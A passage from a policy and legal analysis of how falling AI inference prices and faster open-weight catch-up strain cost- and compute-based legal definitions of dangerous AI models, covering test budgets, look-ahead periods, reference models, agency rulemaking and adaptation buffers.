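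Reasoning models write out long intermediate steps before they answer, so they can have a lower price per token and still cost more per answer. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) therefore multiplies token prices by the number of tokens each model used to complete a benchmark. It focuses on models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. Among these, the cost of a given score fell roughly 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. The figure for programming is much less certain than the one for science, because it is based on 21 prices rather than 138.

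Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report a similar measure for five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. The cost of a given score fell 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75 per cent on a set of hard science questions cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

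Other researchers measure prices across the market, including models that a buyer seeking the lowest price would not choose. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that token prices halved every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimated how prices change when capability stays the same, using an index like those that statistical agencies use for computers. The index fell by about 40 per cent a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 10 to 59 per cent.

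A legal cost test would ideally use the price of a completed task. Zhu reported a result for this in the first version but withdrew it in the November 2026 version. The result relied on token counts from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had applied to all the earlier months. Those data are consistent with either a rise or a fall in the price per task.

### How long until a cost crosses a limit?

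If a cost starts at C0 and falls by a factor of r each year, it is C0/r^t after t years. The time it takes to reach a limit C* is therefore:

t = ln(C0/C*) / ln(r)

The table applies this to a harmful result that costs $10,000 today and a rule that covers anything costing $100 or less.

| What falls in price | Yearly fall | Time from $10,000 to $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens at fixed performance, fastest case | 900-fold | 0.7 years |
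| Tokens at fixed performance, slowest case | 9-fold | 2.1 years |
| A given benchmark score, five benchmarks | 13-fold | 1.8 years |
| A given benchmark score, three benchmarks | 5- to 10-fold | 2.9 to 2.0 years |
| Tokens by market tier | 1.6- to 1.9-fold | 10.3 to 7.3 years |
| Tokens across the market, at constant capability | 1.7-fold | 9.0 years |

At 50-fold a year, which is within Epoch AI's range, the fall would take 1.2 years.

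An attacker can look for the cheapest model capable of the task, so estimates of how far prices have fallen for a given benchmark score suit a legal test better than market averages. These estimates may still overstate the fall. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* explains that developers may tune models for widely used benchmarks, though this cannot account for the whole fall. A cheap new model that matches an older one on such a benchmark could do worse on a harmful task that nobody has trained it for.

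The formula also assumes a constant rate, but Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a new level of performance fell at a rate of 75-fold a year at first and only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that developers can briefly charge a premium before competitors catch up. The cost of a new capability therefore falls fastest when regulators have had the least time to study it. If the rate slows steadily over those two years, a brand-new $10,000 capability reaches $100 in about 1.4 years, while a two-year-old capability that still costs $10,000 would take three years or more.

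Some costs do not depend on inference at all. If L is the part that stays the same, the formula becomes:

t = ln((C0 − L)/(C* − L)) / ln(r)

Suppose $8,000 of the $10,000 is for inference and $2,000 is for equipment and labour, and inference gets ten times cheaper each year. The total falls to $2,500 in 1.2 years but never reaches $1,000, because equipment and labour still cost $2,000. In the virus laboratory trial, tokens were a tiny part of the cost, so cheaper inference would barely have changed the total. Finding flaws in software happens almost entirely on computers, so the simple formula is a much better guide there.

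### New models and old weights

Zhu also found that the prices of individual models fell by only about 7 per cent a year while the models stayed on sale. The rest of the fall came from new models that offered more capability at a similar price. Half of the total change happened in two months, February and September 2025, and the index did not fall from January to July 2026.

When a rule judges models one at a time, the relevant cost is that of running each particular model. For an open-weight model downloaded last year, that cost depends mainly on hardware and on the efficiency of the software that runs it, so it doesn't fall tenfold because a better model has come out. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) reports that the performance per dollar of machine learning chips doubled about every two years, or grew 1.4-fold a year. At that rate, and with no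 other improvement, the cost of producing a result with the same weights would take about 13 years to fall from $10,000 to $100.

A regulator who assumed that the price of using an existing model falls 10-fold each year would therefore probably overestimate how quickly it gets cheaper to misuse. The larger risk is that someone releases a different model that gets the same result for less. The cost of using the old weights can also drop suddenly if people find a better way to elicit the capability or publish a modified copy, and no price index measures these drops.

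### Buying performance with more inference

Old capabilities are getting cheaper to use, but the newest ones have become more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the most advanced models on benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. On the science benchmark, about half the progress was associated with higher spending. The trend continued on a smaller scale in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.1 cost $3.69 per task on one index, up from $3.14 for Fable 5, even though Anthropic had cut one of its charges by 75 per cent.

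Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that inference bills are rising because models now complete longer tasks. By its estimate, a leading model costs about 3 per cent as much as a human for tasks it completes half the time, and this ratio has not risen. If that is right, a high inference bill for a long task is weak evidence that the capability is impractical, since the bill may still be far below what an expert would charge.

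Inference scaling means using more computation on each request to improve results. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites an estimate that a tenfold increase in inference can improve performance as much as a 3- to 10-fold increase in pre-training computation. The gains often level off once inference has grown by a few orders of magnitude. They are largest for tasks that need long, methodical work and have objectively checkable answers, such as some mathematics and programming. Developing many software exploits probably fits that description, because an attacker can test whether they work.

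Ord concludes that high inference requirements limit large-scale use of a model more than use for a handful of tasks. If a model needs 100 times as much inference to perform well, the same chips can handle only 1 per cent as many tasks. Stealing its weights, or downloading them if they are open, then saves little money for someone who wants to run it on a large scale. But a person who wants information about a chemical or biological weapon may need good performance only a few times and can afford the extra inference, so more models become good enough for the purpose.

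A test that measures the cost of each result at a normal setting would miss this, so testing the same model for weapons would require a much larger budget than testing it for mass fraud.

Developers can also use heavy inference during training, by letting an existing model work on problems for a long time and then training the next model on its answers. Ord warns that policymakers could know less about the most advanced models if developers work this way, because much of the progress would happen inside the company. A definition that applies only to publicly released models would not cover a dangerous model that a company uses only internally.

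### How quickly open models catch up

Besides price, misusers of a hosted model face a provider that can refuse requests and close accounts. That obstacle disappears when an open-weight model reaches the same capability. Epoch AI found in 2025 that open models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the leading models. Gundlach and colleagues cite a lag of a few months to a year for open-weight models generally. In their November 2025 data, open models made up much of the low- and medium-cost range on the science benchmark, while hosted models had most of the best scores.

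A capability that first appears in a hosted model is likely to be available without a provider's safeguards about a year later. For a particular dangerous skill, the lag could be longer if the developers of open models leave the relevant material out of training, or shorter if a strong open model needs only a little fine-tuning. General benchmarks cannot distinguish these cases, so a regulator would have to test the open models on the dangerous task.

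A shortage of chips could slow the fall in prices. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* noted that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply. It also estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, faster than the 2.6-fold growth in raw computing capacity. Tom's Hardware reports that token use grew more than 25-fold over a similar period. Tokens from a small model need much less computation than tokens from a large one, so these figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that users quickly take up cheaper inference. Data centres also need electricity, and new power plants and grid connections take years to build.

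Scarce computing power offers some protection against mass fraud but very little against an attack that has to work only once. A criminal group that wanted to run a million agents would have to compete with legitimate customers for chips, but one that needed a few machines for a weekend could still rent them, perhaps at a higher price.

### One capability under three definitions

As computing gets cheaper, tests based on ease cover more models and training-cost floors cover fewer. The example below follows one dangerous capability. The first model to have it takes 8×10^26 operations to train, at the earlier assumed price of $139 million per 10^26. Each year another developer trains a new model with the same capability. As in the earlier example, the computation needed halves every nine months. Each year the price of computing falls by 29 per cent, and the cost of a harmful result from the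 newest model falls tenfold.

| Years after the first model | Cost of a harmful result | Training compute | Training cost | Covered if the result costs $500 or less | Covered if training cost over $100 million | Covered if training used over 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10,000 | 8×10^26 | $1.1 billion | No | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | $1,000 | 3.2×10^26 | $312 million | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | $100 | 1.3×10^26 | $88 million | Yes | No | Yes |
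| 3 | $10 | 5×10^25 | $25 million | Yes | No | No |

By the third year, neither training threshold covers the new model, although it can do the same harm as the first and costs a thousandth as much to misuse. Both thresholds would still cover the largest new models. Hindustan Times cites research showing that the cost of training leading models has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, much faster than computing gets cheaper.

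As training runs grow, the fixed compute threshold covers more models that add little danger. Raising the threshold to exclude those models would exempt efficient models like the ones in the table even sooner.

The ease test tracks the danger better in this example, but it has the same weakness that became apparent in autodialer law with smartphones. Once almost any general-purpose model can produce a harmful result for $10, the test covers almost all of them and no longer helps a regulator decide which models to examine.

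### Test budgets and look-ahead periods

The simplest remedy is to write the test budget into the definition. A rule could cover a model if a small team with ordinary machine-learning skills gets the harmful result from it for $10,000 or less. A fixed dollar budget buys more computation as prices fall, so later tests become more demanding without an amendment to the rule. Fixing the budget in dollars is appropriate if attackers' budgets stay about the same.

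A budget set in tokens is no more stable than one set in money. Epoch AI reports that reaching about 27 per cent on a difficult mathematics benchmark took one OpenAI model 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and a newer one about 5 million that December. The cost fell only about threefold because the newer model's tokens were more expensive. A fixed token limit would therefore have greatly overstated the fall in cost.

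The main objection to a stated budget is that someone has to guess what attackers can spend. A regulator who assumes $10,000 learns nothing about what an attacker with $1 million could do. The regulator could ask testers to report how the success rate changes as spending rises, which would show whether it was still improving when they reached the spending limit. But this takes more testing, and results from the day of release would still become outdated as inference prices fall.

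A look-ahead period helps keep a definition current by taking into account what a capability will cost later. Recital 26 of the GDPR already calls for data holders to consider technological developments. For AI, a rule could cover any capability likely to cost B or less within T years. A tester could check this today by spending B × r^T, where r is the factor by which prices are assumed to fall each year. With a limit of $1,000 and a two-year period, the budget is $1,000 × r², so it depends heavily on the assumed fall in price.

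| Assumed yearly fall | Budget for a test today |
|---|---|
| 1.4-fold (hardware alone) | $2,000 |
| 1.7-fold (Zhu's index) | $2,800 |
| 5-fold | $25,000 |
| 10-fold | $100,000 |
| 50-fold | $2.5 million |

The budgets differ by a factor of more than a thousand, and a developer would have good reason to argue for the lowest. The choice is easier once the rule's drafters specify what they are forecasting. For a decision about releasing particular weights, the rule should start from the hardware rate, because the weights will not improve, and add a margin for better elicitation. The 5- to 50-fold rates help predict when somebody will offer the same capability more cheaply in a new model, so they are more useful for deciding when hospitals or software companies need to be ready.

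### Comparing one model with another

A relative threshold avoids the need for forecasts by covering whichever models are most advanced at the time, as the EU AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities does. Zhu's work gives this method some support, because it suggests that rankings of models are much more reliable than measurements of how far apart the models are. Zhu found signs that six of the benchmarks behind the capability scale might have leaked into models' training data. Removing those benchmarks hardly changed the ranking of the models (the correlation between the two rankings was 0.998), but it reduced the estimated price fall from between 40 and 59 per cent a year, depending on the statistical method, to about 30 per cent.

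A rule that covers models matching the leader requires only a ranking, but a rule that covers models "within 10 per cent of the leader's capability" also requires measuring how far each model is behind the leader. The result could then change with the choice of benchmarks, which is open to argument.

A relative threshold stops covering a capability just as it becomes cheap enough for many people to misuse. A legislature could keep a model covered for as long as it is in use, but new models that reach the same level would not be covered. The May 2024 text of SB 1047 covered such models by using the performance of 2024 models as a permanent standard. Over time, however, a permanent standard covers nearly every new model.

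A more specific comparison uses a reference object. The Supreme Court judged a pistol kit against a starter gun, and a regulator could similarly judge new models against a named open-weight model that it had already tested and accepted. A new model would be covered if the same team could get the harmful result from it for less than from the reference model. Suppose the result costs $2,000 with the reference model and $500 with the new one. If hardware becomes ten times cheaper, the costs drop to $200 and $50. The result still costs a quarter as much with the new model, so nobody has to revise a dollar figure.

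The stable ratio is also the weakness of this remedy. At $200, the reference model itself may have become too easy to misuse, but a new model that is no worse would still pass because the comparison measures only what the new model adds. A regulator would need to retest the reference model from time to time and replace it if the result was no longer acceptable. The rule would also have to specify which difference counts when a new model is cheaper but less reliable than the reference.

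### Who may change the definition

These remedies all require someone to revise a budget, a forecast or a reference model. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* compares statutory and regulatory definitions. A statute is harder to challenge in court and has more democratic legitimacy, but amending it takes a new legislative vote. An agency can usually act faster and has more technical expertise. The study also describes a combination in which the legislature sets a general definition and an agency fills in and updates the details.

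Several AI rules provide for updates to their technical criteria. Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to set technical conditions for reporting and to update them "as needed on a regular basis". The EU AI Act lets the European Commission amend the compute threshold and add benchmarks as algorithms and hardware improve. The final text of SB 1047 would have let a state agency set new compute thresholds from 2027, with the original ones staying in force if the agency did nothing. This default avoids a gap in the law, but it leaves an outdated threshold in place if the agency is too overworked to replace it.

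Updating a legal definition is slow in the United States even when an agency has the power to do it. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a federal agency changing a binding rule must normally publish a proposal, invite comments, respond to the significant ones and publish the final rule at least 30 days before it takes effect. ATF took about a year to get from its proposed definition of "readily" to the final one, and the Supreme Court upheld it three years later. If the cost of a capability falls tenfold a year, a dollar figure that was correct in the proposal would be about ten times too high when the rule became final a year later.

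An agency can skip notice and comment when it has good cause, such as an emergency, but courts read that exception narrowly, and a foreseeable price trend fits it poorly. Rules on military or foreign affairs are also exempt. Congress has separately exempted export controls from most of these procedures, which helps explain how officials could revise the MTOPS limit so often. That exemption also gave outsiders less opportunity to question the industry's predictions before a new limit took effect.

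The agency also needs authority from Congress to set the figure. After *Loper Bright*, an agency that interpreted "easily modify" as $10,000 one year and $2,000 the next would have trouble defending both figures as the best reading of the same words. If Congress expressly tells the agency to set the figure, a court checks whether the agency stayed within that authority and gave good reasons, but does not choose its own figure.

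Congress therefore has to be fairly specific. A statute could require an agency to set a test budget for each listed harm and revise it every year, considering inference prices, the skill of likely attackers and the capabilities of open-weight models. Specific instructions would also help the agency defend its decisions under the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of vast economic and political significance. An agency that used a vague reporting statute to restrict the release of most new AI models would clearly be open to challenge under that doctrine. Congress must also provide an intelligible principle to guide the agency's choices, and a list of harms and factors would probably be enough.

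Even with clear authority, the agency has to defend its evidence. A developer challenging a new figure could cite Zhu to argue that prices fall by 40 per cent a year, while a supporter of the rule could cite Roodman and Bye to argue that they fall 13-fold. The agency would be safer if it explained which price it was tracking and why. It could also base the figure on its own tests of the dangerous task, which would be stronger evidence than a price index for chess puzzles and science questions.

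Congress could avoid repeated rulemaking by writing an automatic adjustment into the statute, as it does for benefits that rise with inflation. The limit might change every January according to a published index of inference prices. This would be quick and predictable. But the methods behind inflation indices have been agreed for decades, while Zhu's rate changes substantially with the choice of benchmarks and statistical treatment. Whoever published the index would in effect decide which models the law covers. At present, an automatic adjustment seems safer for a reporting duty than for a ban.

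### Preparing for wider access

The other remedies try to keep a definition accurate. Policymakers could also accept that most capabilities will become cheap, and use the time before that happens to reduce the damage. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, calls this time an adaptation buffer. It starts when a leading model first shows a dangerous capability and ends when the capability is widely available. During the buffer, software companies can fix flaws that the new models find, banks can change how they verify customers, and laboratories that make DNA can screen orders better.

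A definition used this way triggers a warning rather than a restriction, so mistakes do less harm. If regulators wrongly classify a harmless model as dangerous, some people prepare for a threat that does not arrive, but nobody loses access to the model. Regulators can therefore use a broad test and a generous budget. Falling prices are also less of a problem for the definition, since the warning is meant to prepare people for them.

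The estimates above suggest how long a buffer might last. If open models are about a year behind, safeguards on hosted models provide roughly a year of protection. If prices fall 13-fold a year, the price of using a capability drops from $10,000 to $100 in 1.8 years, and the price of a new one may drop faster. That is enough time to repair a web browser, whose users receive updates automatically. It is much less likely to be enough for hospital equipment or industrial control systems, which owners may keep for decades and cannot easily switch off for repairs.

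For some harms, a year or two of preparation may not produce an adequate defence. A new pathogen could spread before anyone has developed and distributed a vaccine, and the attacker would need to succeed only once. Restrictions on access are easier to justify for such harms, even if they only delay the capability's spread, because the delay gives defenders more time. If a developer keeps its weights private for six months longer, defenders gain up to six months, provided no other developer releases an equally dangerous model in the meantime.

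The buffer also starts late if the people who need to prepare don't know about the capability. A developer may use a model internally for months before announcing it, and the US government's threshold for covered frontier models is classified. A hospital cannot act on a warning that only the developer and the National Security Agency have seen. A law that relied on adaptation would need to require developers to report dangerous capabilities when they first find them, including in unreleased models, and require the government to give defenders enough detail to act on.
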